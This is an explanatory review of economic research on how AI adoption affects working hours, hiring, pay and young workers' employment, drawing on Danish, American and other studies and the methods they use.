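Hours = β·(exposure × 2023) + controls

Exposure runs from the 1st to the 100th percentile, and the second factor is 1 in 2023 and 0 in 2022. The controls include a constant for each occupation, so β measures whether hours grew more in occupations with higher exposure. The estimate was 0.075 hours a week per percentile. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile therefore corresponds to 3.75 more hours of work a week, which is more than 10% of the average, and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

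The researchers then repeated the analysis for the whole period from 2004. This time they measured exposure by having a language model compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents, for inventions ranging from handwriting recognition to lane detection in cars.

| Comparison | Extra work per week, 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|
| 2023 against 2022, generative AI | 3.75 hours |
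| 2004–2023, all AI, between occupations | 2.25 hours |
| 2004–2023, all AI, within the same occupation over time | 1.15 hours |

The 2.25-hour figure partly reflects permanent differences between jobs. Management analysts have high exposure to AI and barbers have low exposure, but their hours would differ even without it. Comparing each occupation with itself over time removes such differences and halves the estimate.

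Jiang and colleagues suggest that people work longer because AI makes an hour of their work more valuable. They compare this to William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase demand for coal. The link between AI and longer hours was stronger where AI complements human work than where it replaces it, and where workers have little bargaining power. They also found that in jobs suited to remote work, hours rose more after 2020 where employers had more scope to monitor staff with AI. In that case the extra hours would come from closer supervision, not from saved time.

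#### Why 3.75 hours is probably too much

The estimate for ChatGPT is so large that it is hard to explain by people using it. If the share of workers using generative AI was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 more hours per week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Thirty points is a high assumption for 2023, since fewer than three in ten American workers used generative AI for work in a given week even in late 2024. The effect per person could be smaller if AI also lengthened the days of people who did not use it, for example because they feared for their jobs, but this would have had to happen within a year.

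Other changes may have contributed. People can do many of the highly exposed office jobs from home, and working arrangements were still settling after the pandemic. The equation allows for different trends by industry and by state, but not for every change in particular occupations. Two years of data cannot show whether hours in those occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. Each person also describes only one day, and working time varies so much from day to day that the estimate must have a wide margin of error.

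The within-occupation estimate of 1.15 hours is more plausible, but it covers two decades of AI in general, nearly all of them before chatbots.

### Do these findings contradict the Danish result?

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. The table shows how the same change in an office worker's day would affect three measures.

| Change | Danish recorded hours | ActivTrak's workday | Time diary |
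|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour of paid overtime | longer | longer | longer |
| One hour of unpaid work in the evening | same | longer, often by several hours | longer by one hour |
| One hour of work moved from afternoon to evening | same | longer | same |
| More tasks in the same hours | same | same | same |
| Home an hour early on full pay | same | shorter | shorter |

The Berkeley observations are compatible with the Danish data, because people can take on more tasks, and even work in the evening, without any change in the hours their employer pays for. Most Danish users also said they used the time they saved for other tasks. ActivTrak's gap is compatible with the Danish data too, whether it reflects unpaid work or long days that people already worked before they used AI.

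In the randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot, workers who got the tool spent less time on e-mail, including outside working hours, whereas ActivTrak claims that time in e-mail doubles. Copilot is only one tool, but the trial's result deserves more weight because it had a comparison group.

The time diaries are harder to reconcile with the Danish results. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users, so they would have missed any increase in working hours that both groups shared. But if paid hours in the 11 Danish occupations had grown by 10% while hours in all other occupations stayed the same, the 11 occupations' share of the country's hours would have risen from 20% to 21.6%. It stayed at about 20%. Hours in Denmark could therefore have increased as much as in the American diaries only if most of the extra hours were unpaid or jobs disappeared at the same time.

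Unpaid work is a reasonable explanation for salaried staff but a weaker one for hourly workers, and Jiang and colleagues found the link between exposure and longer hours among hourly workers too, in the data from 2004 to 2023. For these workers, the two countries' results seem to differ, and the reason could be the labour markets, the period or a flaw in either comparison. The diaries can't show which reason is right because each person fills in only one, so there is no record of how long the same worker's day was before she started using AI.

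## Hiring and pay in firms that adopt AI

A firm can use AI to get the same work done with fewer people while its existing staff keep the same hours and pay. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not reveal this, because the people the firm never hired are in neither group. Two Danish studies have therefore looked at employers, and their results on employment differ. Humlum and Vestergaard found that up to December 2024, employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed much as it did elsewhere. Economists at Denmark's central bank found that by late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was about 11% below its earlier trend, relative to firms that did not use AI. Neither study found an effect on pay.

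### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workplaces by whether staff said their employer encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of staff said it did. Colleagues mostly gave the same answer, so their reports seem a fair guide to the employer's policy. The registers cover everyone on a workplace's payroll, so the researchers could follow total employment, not just survey respondents. They again used difference-in-differences, with November 2022 as the starting point.

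Total recorded hours followed the same trend in both groups. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than 2%, which would be two full-time jobs in a workplace of 100. Total pay showed no difference either, so average pay per hour can't have changed much. Workplaces that also offered training and a company chatbot looked no different from the rest.

Humlum and Vestergaard also followed the people who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT came out, including those who later left. Their hours did not fall relative to those of comparable workers elsewhere, and they were no more likely to change occupation. This partly makes up for the people the survey could not reach. But Statistics Denmark found the workplaces through their June 2024 employees, so a firm that had already closed its whole customer support department could not be in the customer support sample.

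The researchers rule out monthly changes in job turnover above 0.5% of employment, but smaller changes could add up. If monthly hiring fell by 0.4% of employment and as many people left as before, a workplace would be nearly 10% smaller after two years. The result for total hours rules out a fall of that size, so it is better evidence.

#### The fall in early-career jobs

The share of workers who are early-career (aged 22 to 25) has fallen in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, customer support, legal work and marketing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the United States, where employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% behind that of their less exposed peers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in the Danish decline between workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had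 not. They rule out an effect on the early-career share larger than a third of a percentage point, or one young worker in a workplace of 300.

They use this limit to work out how much of the national decline chatbots could explain. The early-career share was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Suppose that every encouraging workplace had suffered the largest fall the data allow. Since 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, the national share would have fallen by:

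0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is a little under a quarter of the 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard call this worst case small, and their central estimate is about zero.

However, the calculation treats workplaces that don't encourage chatbots as unaffected, even though at least four in ten workers there use them. If chatbots had reduced the hiring of young people equally at both kinds of workplace, the comparison would show no effect. It would also miss hiring freezes in anticipation of AI if they were equally common at both. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes and the general state of the economy as possible causes of the decline.

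### Firms that first used AI in 2023

The central bank's study, published in September 2026, uses a yearly survey in which Statistics Denmark asks firms what technology they use. The survey belongs to an EU-wide programme that dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark still asked them that year. Bonin and colleagues could therefore identify firms that had no AI in 2022 and were using it in 2023. They linked the survey answers to the monthly pay records of everyone the firms employed. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, lists 4,468 firms with about 747,000 workers.

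The early start matters because firms adjust their staffing slowly and because firms without AI are becoming scarce. Among the surveyed firms, AI use rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, almost entirely because more of them used it to generate text and code. Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59% of Danish firms use AI.

#### Comparing a firm with its own past

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive and to employ more educated staff, and they may have been growing at a different rate before adopting it. Bonin and colleagues therefore estimated how fast each firm was growing in 2021 and 2022, projected that growth forward, and measured how far the firm later deviated from the projection. They then compared the deviations of adopters with those of non-adopters in the same industry and month.

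| | Firm with AI | Firm without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in January 2023 | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly growth before 2023 | 6% | 2% |
| Staff in January 2025 if that growth had continued | 56.2 | 52 |
| Actual staff in January 2025 | 52 | 52 |
| Behind its own path | 7.4% | 0% |

The firm with AI is 7.4% behind, although it has grown and nobody has lost a job. In simplified notation, the equation in the slides is:

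Ỹ = industry + size + month + βₜ·AI + ε

Ỹ is the logarithm of a firm's employment, with its earlier trend and usual seasonal variation removed. AI is 1 for firms that first used AI in 2023 and 0 for firms that never adopted it. βₜ is how much further adopters' employment has departed from its earlier path than non-adopters' has in month t, counting from January 2023.

#### What happened to staff numbers

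The employment gap between adopters and non-adopters opened in 2023 and widened steadily, to about 6% after two years and about 11% by late 2025. For a firm that would otherwise have had 50 staff, an 11% gap is five or six people. The paper's cover summary describes this as an 11% reduction in employment growth, which is easy to misread as an 11% cut in the growth rate. Such a cut would lower a growth rate of 6% to 5.3%, a far smaller change than the one in the data.

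| Staff at firms that adopted AI | Compared with the earlier path |
|---|---|
| All adopting firms | −11% |
| Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff | about −15% |
| Larger firms | no clear change |
| Occupations most exposed to AI | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |
| People with less than two years at the firm | about −24% |

The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Among these, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing firms without AI, and the gap appears at firms with middling or slower growth. Total employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, but these firms moved jobs from AI-exposed occupations to others.

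Employment at firms that adopted AI fell behind because they hired fewer people; departures did not rise. This is why the shortfall is so large among recent recruits and why these firms' workforces have become older. The fall in hiring was sharpest among young people with university degrees. Even a small cut in hiring adds up over time. For example, a firm of 50 that loses ten people a year and replaces eight is six people short after three years.

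Wages did not respond, but according to the slides this is partly a result of the design. A small firm that needs fewer graduates still has to pay those it hires about what other employers would. Any general fall in graduates' pay would therefore be part of the missing intercept. The mix of staff also changed, which can itself shift the average wage.

The shortfall is too small to show up in total Danish employment, because small adopters employ too few people. Industries more exposed to AI have lost jobs relative to others, and Bonin and colleagues calculated that about a quarter of this relative loss comes from adopters falling behind other firms in their industry. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI.

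#### Reasons for caution

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Managers may decide to adopt AI and limit hiring as parts of one plan, for instance because they expect a weak market. About half of adopters also said that AI had not yet been profitable, which is a little surprising if it had enabled the small adopters to do without one worker in seven. However, the firms that did find it profitable could be the ones that hired less.

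The extended path is another weak point. Nobody knows how fast a firm would have grown in 2025 without AI, and 2021 and 2022 were unusual years because economies were recovering from the pandemic. A firm that grew by 8% a year in that period and then settled back to 4% would be about 11% behind its path after three years, with or without AI. Comparing adopters with other firms in the industry partly corrects for this, since those firms' growth may have slowed too. But if future adopters grew unusually fast during the recovery, their growth could have slowed more when it ended. Their shortfall would then widen steadily, as it does in the data.

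In the two years before 2023, adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their paths. This is weaker evidence that the groups are comparable than it would be in most studies of this kind, because the researchers fitted each firm's path to those same two years, so departures from it average roughly zero almost by construction.

The size of the estimate also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. The June slides give a fall of about 8% over two years, while the September paper gives 6%. When the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters before 2023, the fall was about 14%. Together, these estimates are stronger evidence that there was a fall than of how large it was.

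### Why the two Danish studies differ

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | chatbots | AI of any kind |
| Who reported it | workers | firms |
| Adopting group | workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 | firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | workplaces that did not encourage them | firms that reported no AI use |
| Last data | December 2024 | late 2025 |
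| Difference in employment | none, with effects above 2% ruled out | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 |

The later end date can't be the main reason the results differ. Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop almost exactly two years after January 2023, and by then the central bank's adopters were already 6% behind, three times the largest effect that Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates allow. The extra year does explain why the newer figure is as high as 11%.

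Differences in method could account for more. In the example with two firms, both went from 50 to 52 staff, so ordinary difference-in-differences would show no effect, while the central bank's method gives a shortfall of 7.4%. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the firm with AI against its neighbour's growth, and the second against a continuation of its own earlier growth.

Humlum and Vestergaard's pooled equation lies between the two, because it subtracts much of the adopting group's earlier trend. In the example, it would give a shortfall of about 4% for 2024. They found no significant change with that equation either, so the workplaces in their sample probably did not slow down as sharply as the firm in the example. Running each study's method on the other's data would show how much of the disagreement comes from method.

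The studies also define adopters very differently. Only 15% of the firms in the central bank's survey used AI in 2023, so many of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 must have started using AI after 2023. If a third of them had used AI since 2023 and were 6% behind, while the rest had not changed, the average gap would be 2%, about the smallest Humlum and Vestergaard could detect. Chatbot use at workplaces that didn't encourage it would make a difference even harder to detect.

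Firm size could have a similar effect. If the gap at small firms grew in step with the average, it was about 8% at the end of 2024. If small firms employed a quarter of the staff at encouraging workplaces, that gap would lower total employment there by only 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard could test this by splitting their workplaces by size. One result in the June slides is evidence against firm size as a full explanation. Giving larger firms more weight did not change the general pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that employment at larger adopters stayed on its earlier trend.

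The kind of AI firms use probably matters less. Some may use AI other than chatbots, for example to inspect products or forecast sales, but text and code generation account for nearly all of the growth in use. Statistics Denmark asks firms what they use AI for, so the central bank could repeat the analysis for firms that use AI only to generate text.

The different definitions of an adopter, together with firm size, seem the most likely explanation. Both surveys can be linked to the same registers, so researchers could check whether workplaces that encourage chatbot use and belong to small firms that have used AI since 2023 had fallen behind by December 2024. That would answer much of the question.

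#### "No effect on hours"

The central bank's result doesn't contradict the finding about individual workers' hours. If five of a firm's 50 staff leave and aren't replaced, the remaining 45 may each work the same 37 hours a week as before. A survey of those 45 would then correctly find no effect on their hours, even though the firm's total hours had fallen by 10%.

The finding that Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI weakens the broader claim that AI has had no effect on the hours firms pay for. Humlum and Vestergaard's evidence for that claim covers only chatbots, averages over all workplace sizes and ends in 2024. Headlines that said AI had no effect on hours were therefore too general, even for Denmark. Danish employment as a whole has still held up. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's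 central bank, takes this to mean that people who would otherwise have joined the adopting firms found work elsewhere.

### A test with software contracts

The best evidence that AI itself can reduce hiring comes from large multinational firms. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that stored their code on GitHub before GitHub launched the business version of its coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

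In large companies, lawyers, security staff and buyers usually have to approve new software before programmers can install it. They already meet on a fixed schedule to review the GitHub contract. A company whose review fell soon after GitHub Copilot launched could add it easily, while one with a later review had to wait or call a special meeting. The companies had set these dates before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to their hiring plans. Companies that had been through a review were 20 percentage points more likely, a year later, to have Copilot than those still waiting.

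Companies hired about 55 technical staff a quarter before Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the review had reduced this to about 51 among the reviewed companies a year later. Most of these companies had not changed their decision because of the review, so the researchers attribute the whole reduction to the minority that had, and estimate that hiring there fell by 29%, from 55 to 39. Departures did not rise. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff did not fall, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely cause.

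Junior software engineers accounted for most of the decline, with about 40% fewer hired. Companies hired as many experienced engineers as before but became choosier, and the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience. Experiments often find that beginners gain the most from AI on individual tasks. A firm may still want fewer beginners if AI can do much of the simple coding they used to start with.

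Raymond and Dillon's data also show why simple comparisons can mislead. Companies that adopted Copilot early had been hiring more people each month before it came out, so comparing them with other companies could make AI look good for jobs. But hiring also slowed at companies that never adopted Copilot, where the monthly rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Anyone who looked only at adopters before and after adoption would therefore blame AI for a slump that also affected other companies.

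These results make both Danish studies easier to believe, because a sharp fall in hiring can go unnoticed for a long time in a large firm's employment figures. The average company in the sample had 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is 0.2% of its workforce. After two years it would have 128 fewer employees, or 1.6%, which is within the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out. Raymond and Dillon also found no change in total technical staff over the first year.

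### Growth at other adopting firms

Other studies find that employment holds steady or grows at firms that adopt AI. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its advertisements involved work with generative AI, and looked at its foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Portugal, for example, has less say in whether its German headquarters adopts AI, so that decision is less likely to reflect how business is going in Portugal.

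Junior staff came to make up a smaller share of the workforce at these subsidiaries than at comparable ones, mainly because the number of senior staff grew. If a subsidiary with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share drops from 30% to 27% even though no junior jobs are lost. Total employment seems to have grown modestly. Studies that report only the junior share don't show whether companies added seniors, as these subsidiaries did, or hired fewer juniors, as Raymond and Dillon found.

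Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, which a firm can introduce without mentioning them there. Small firms like those behind the Danish result are also unlikely to have foreign subsidiaries.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI raised output per worker by 4% at European firms without reducing employment. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, which may be one reason those firms have not cut jobs. Workers at adopting firms also earned more, but that alone does not show that AI raised their pay, just as the 9% premium among encouraged chatbot users in Denmark did not.

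Their finding on employment may not rule out a fall like the Danish one, depending on how precise it is. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their own analysis with the annual accounts that most studies of AI adoption use, the margin of error ran from about −8% to +5%. A study using such accounts could easily report no effect on employment while monthly payroll data showed a fall of 6%.

There is little firm-level evidence yet on AI agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that job advertisements grew more slowly at companies more exposed to agents. It estimates a company's exposure from how its share price moves with the use of agents across the economy. The result therefore partly reflects investors' expectations, and it does not show which companies use agents.

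### What employers report and expect

About 90% of executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI*, by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reported that AI had not yet changed how many people their firm employed. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, three central banks and Macquarie University asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firm used AI.

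Firms can say they use AI even if they use it very little, which may explain some of those answers. The US Census Bureau surveyed employers in the same months, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 18% used AI in at least one part of the business, or 32% when weighted by employment. More than half of the employers that used AI did so in three or fewer areas, such as sales.

Executives may also fail to connect AI with a job that their firm left unfilled. In the Danish data, firms typically adjusted by not replacing a few people over three years, and executives could give many reasons for that. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence than payroll records, but they make it unlikely that most firms have deliberately cut jobs because of AI.

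The same executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, according to *Firm data on AI*, a summary of the survey. A fall of 0.7% is less than one job in a firm of 100 people. But the average could hide large differences, since it would be the same if one of ten firms of equal size cut 7% of its staff and the rest cut none.

In another survey, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), between 63% and 65% of managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. Those who expected to hire fewer people more often meant entry-level staff. The managers gave only the direction of the change they expected, not its size, so their answers can't be turned into a number of jobs.

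Krogstrup told Bloomberg that Denmark's central bank does not expect AI to affect the country's overall figures materially before the end of 2028, although some groups may see pockets of unemployment, according to ynet's report *מפטרת בלי בעיה*. She thinks Denmark's flexible labour market will help firms adapt and help people whose jobs disappear find new ones.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment on whether such expectations affect hiring before AI does any of the work. Researchers told some employers in tax services how much of their staff's work AI could automate. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, but these employers were no less likely to advertise a job between April and August 2025. The confidence interval runs from −0.19 to +0.50 percentage points, so a sizeable short-term drop is very unlikely. The experiment covers one industry over a few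 months, and firms that change their plans for AI may take longer than that to change their plans for staff.

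## Pay and jobs across whole occupations

A comparison between firms can miss a change that affects a whole occupation, such as a hiring freeze both at firms that use chatbots and at firms that don't. Economists look for such changes by comparing occupations. Their estimates for pay range from a large rise to a fall of about 3%, though much of the large rise may come from a change in how the US government records high earnings. On jobs, the clearest finding is that young Americans' employment has fallen behind in the occupations where AI could do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, partly because the lag began before ChatGPT came out.

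### How exposure studies work

Researchers give each occupation an exposure score for how much of its work AI could do or speed up. They then compare how pay or employment changed after November 2022 in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. This is again difference-in-differences, but it compares occupations instead of people.

Researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI in several ways. Eloundou and colleagues rate each task by whether a language model could greatly shorten it without loss of quality, and Humlum and Vestergaard used this rating to choose their 11 occupations. An older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans matches kinds of AI, such as image generation, to 52 human abilities and then to the occupations that need them. Other researchers look at which tasks people bring to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The scores are mostly consistent in rating managers, lawyers and programmers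 as highly exposed and manual workers as not, but they differ more on education.

Comparing whole occupations can catch part of the missing intercept. If chatbots lowered every marketer's pay by 2%, a comparison of marketers with plumbers would show it. If plumbers' pay fell too, perhaps because former marketers took up plumbing, the drop shared by both occupations would still cancel out.

An exposure score doesn't measure whether people in an occupation use AI. If half the workers in exposed occupations use it and a fifth of the others do, a 2% pay rise for users would make average pay growth in the two groups differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

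A bigger problem is that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) compared the most exposed quarter of American workers, which includes lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes waiters and truck drivers. Before ChatGPT, the most exposed group had 3.6 more years of education and was eight times as likely to have a college degree. Any other change after 2022 that affected the two groups differently can look like an effect of AI.

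### A large rise in American earnings

Chen and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from January 2010 to August 2025. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that appeared in people's requests to Claude, and counted the half with the highest scores as exposed. In an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, earnings in the exposed half rose by $96 a week and unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, relative to the other half. But unemployment in the two halves had been moving differently before ChatGPT, so they turned to synthetic difference-in-differences, a method meant to correct for this.

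The method builds a better comparison group by combining occupations. Suppose weekly pay in an exposed occupation was rising by $20 a year before ChatGPT, while bus drivers' pay rose by $10 and electricians' by $30. Neither is a good match alone, but the average of the two also rose by $20. If that average keeps rising by $20 a year after ChatGPT and pay in the exposed occupation rises by $30, the estimated effect after one year is $10 a week.

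In simplified notation, the method chooses τ, the effect of exposure, together with the constants μ, αᵢ and δₜ, to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ωᵢ·λₜ·(Yᵢₜ − μ − αᵢ − δₜ − τ·Wᵢₜ)²

Yᵢₜ is average earnings in occupation i in month t. Wᵢₜ is 1 for an exposed occupation after ChatGPT came out and 0 otherwise. The constants αᵢ and δₜ account for permanent differences between occupations and changes common to all of them. The weights ωᵢ are larger for comparison occupations that together followed the same earnings path as the exposed one before ChatGPT, and the weights λₜ are larger for the earlier months that best predict later earnings. An ordinary estimate would weight every occupation and month equally.

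Chen and colleagues did this separately for each exposed occupation and averaged the results. Earnings rose by $89 a week in January 2010 prices (about $130 in 2025 prices), and unemployment rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The estimated change in earnings was positive for most occupations but negative for some.

An effect of $130 a week is very large for such a short time, almost 9% for someone earning $1,500. If four in ten workers in exposed occupations used AI and only they gained, each would have gained over $300 a week on average. In the raw figures, weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed occupations and $60 in the others between December 2022 and August 2025, so the gap widened by about $45, much less than the estimated $130. Much of the estimate therefore seems to depend on which occupations and months got the most weight.

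#### A change in how the survey records high pay

The survey does not report the exact pay of the highest earners. Until March 2023, it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884.61 a week as earning exactly that amount. In April 2023, the Census Bureau began replacing this cap with the average pay of the top 3% of earners, which is higher, and it finished a year later. The recorded pay of the highest earners therefore rose even if they had not had a raise.

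This happened almost entirely in exposed occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that 11.5% of records in the most exposed quarter were at the old cap, against 0.7% in the least exposed quarter. If people above the cap earned an average of $4,000 a week, the switch alone would raise average weekly pay by $128 in the most exposed quarter and $8 in the least exposed. That $120 difference is about $80 in 2010 prices, close to the $89 that Chen and colleagues attribute to language models.

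The $4,000 is an assumption, and the artefact is probably smaller when halves are compared than when extreme quarters are. But Chen and colleagues mention the change in the cap and describe no correction for it. They also report that the sharpest rise in exposed occupations came in 2024 and 2025, when the new rule was largely or fully in place. Their result is weak evidence of a pay rise until someone repeats the analysis with the cap held constant.

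### Other estimates for pay

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the same survey up to June 2026 and did correct for the cap, by treating each capped figure as a minimum. They found that a typical graduate with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3% less than they would have otherwise. Allowing for the margin of error, the loss was between about 1.6% and 4.7%. Workers with less schooling lost much less.

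Most of their paper is about how schooling and experience relate to pay. In exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% more pay before ChatGPT and about 6.9% more afterwards. An extra year of experience became worth slightly more to people near the start of their careers and slightly less to those with 25 years of experience. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI has made textbook knowledge less valuable, while judgement gained through practice has kept its value.

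The estimated 3% loss in pay is less certain than the change in the value of schooling. It depends on how pay in exposed occupations would have grown without chatbots, compared with pay in jobs such as waiting tables, while the schooling result compares people with different amounts of education in the same occupation. A 3% loss would not contradict the Danish study, since it could have affected chatbot users and non-users equally.

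Other estimates are closer to zero. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Davis, plots wage growth since autumn 2022 against AI exposure for 205 American occupations and finds an almost perfectly flat line. The relationship varied slightly with how much experience raises pay. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points slower in occupations where experienced staff earn no more than beginners, and 0.2 points faster in those where experience pays especially well.

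Finland is a closer comparison for Denmark. *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* covers every wage earner in the country for two years after ChatGPT came out. It uses the same synthetic method as Chen and colleagues but reports no significant change in wages or employment, even when comparing more and less exposed occupations of the same broad type.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand (2026)* reports slower wage growth between 2019 and 2023 in American occupations more exposed to AI. But it compares only 22 broad occupational groups, and about three fifths of the difference already existed between 2015 and 2019.

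| Source | Data | Pay in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | US household survey to August 2025 | +$89 a week in 2010 prices |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | same survey to June 2026, corrected for the cap | about −3% for a typical graduate |
| Davis | 205 US occupations since autumn 2022 | no relation on average |
| *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* | all Finnish wage earners, two years after ChatGPT | no significant change |

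### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, whose title refers to young workers as an early warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

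Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is the shortfall in the exposed occupations relative to the others. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

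The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept growing. Older workers show no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The decline among the young appears in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand whole tasks over to it, but not in those where they mostly work on tasks with it. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference.

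Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to say that AI caused the shortfall, and they give several reasons for doubt:

- **Education.** Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data can hardly separate exposure to AI from a bad market for graduates. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people get from a degree.
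- **The firms.** ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and following the same firms throughout leaves out new ones. In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points by 2024, and could have been zero, while the payroll data gave 13. The two sources agree well for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.
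- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue mainly from timing. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of being out of work and claiming in each of 22 occupational groups. In the exposed groups, this risk started to rise in early 2022. It levelled off after ChatGPT came out later that year, although a growing effect of AI should have pushed it higher.

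One possible cause is interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise in March 2022. Frank and colleagues found a large effect when they left interest rates out of their analysis, and a researcher could easily have attributed it to AI. Once they allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release no longer stood out. Other possible causes they mention are the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, a tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ, and remote work.

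Unemployment insurance claims don't reliably show a fall in entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined over 10 million LinkedIn profiles, with data up to December 2024. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in the most exposed jobs, and this decline too began months before ChatGPT was released. They were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

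Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline started early but argue that it has gone too far to be a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points in the pandemic, returned to its old level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, though their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may suit factories better than offices. The gap also kept widening after interest rates started to fall.

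In their reply, Frank and colleagues note that the gap in the payroll data widened gradually instead of jumping in November 2022. That fits a cause from before ChatGPT, but it also fits slow adoption of AI by employers. Frank and colleagues have the stronger case about how the decline began. But the payroll data run to June 2026, and it is hard to explain all of the later decline by the end of a boom or by interest rates. AI is a plausible reason for part of it, but neither study can show how large a part, because neither has data on which firms use AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't can get closer to an answer. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on total pay or recorded hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, while economists at the central bank found that firms hired fewer people than expected after adopting AI.

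### No link in the economy as a whole

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. They wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI remained steady. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share in highly exposed jobs should have fallen. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but most of the shift was already under way in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

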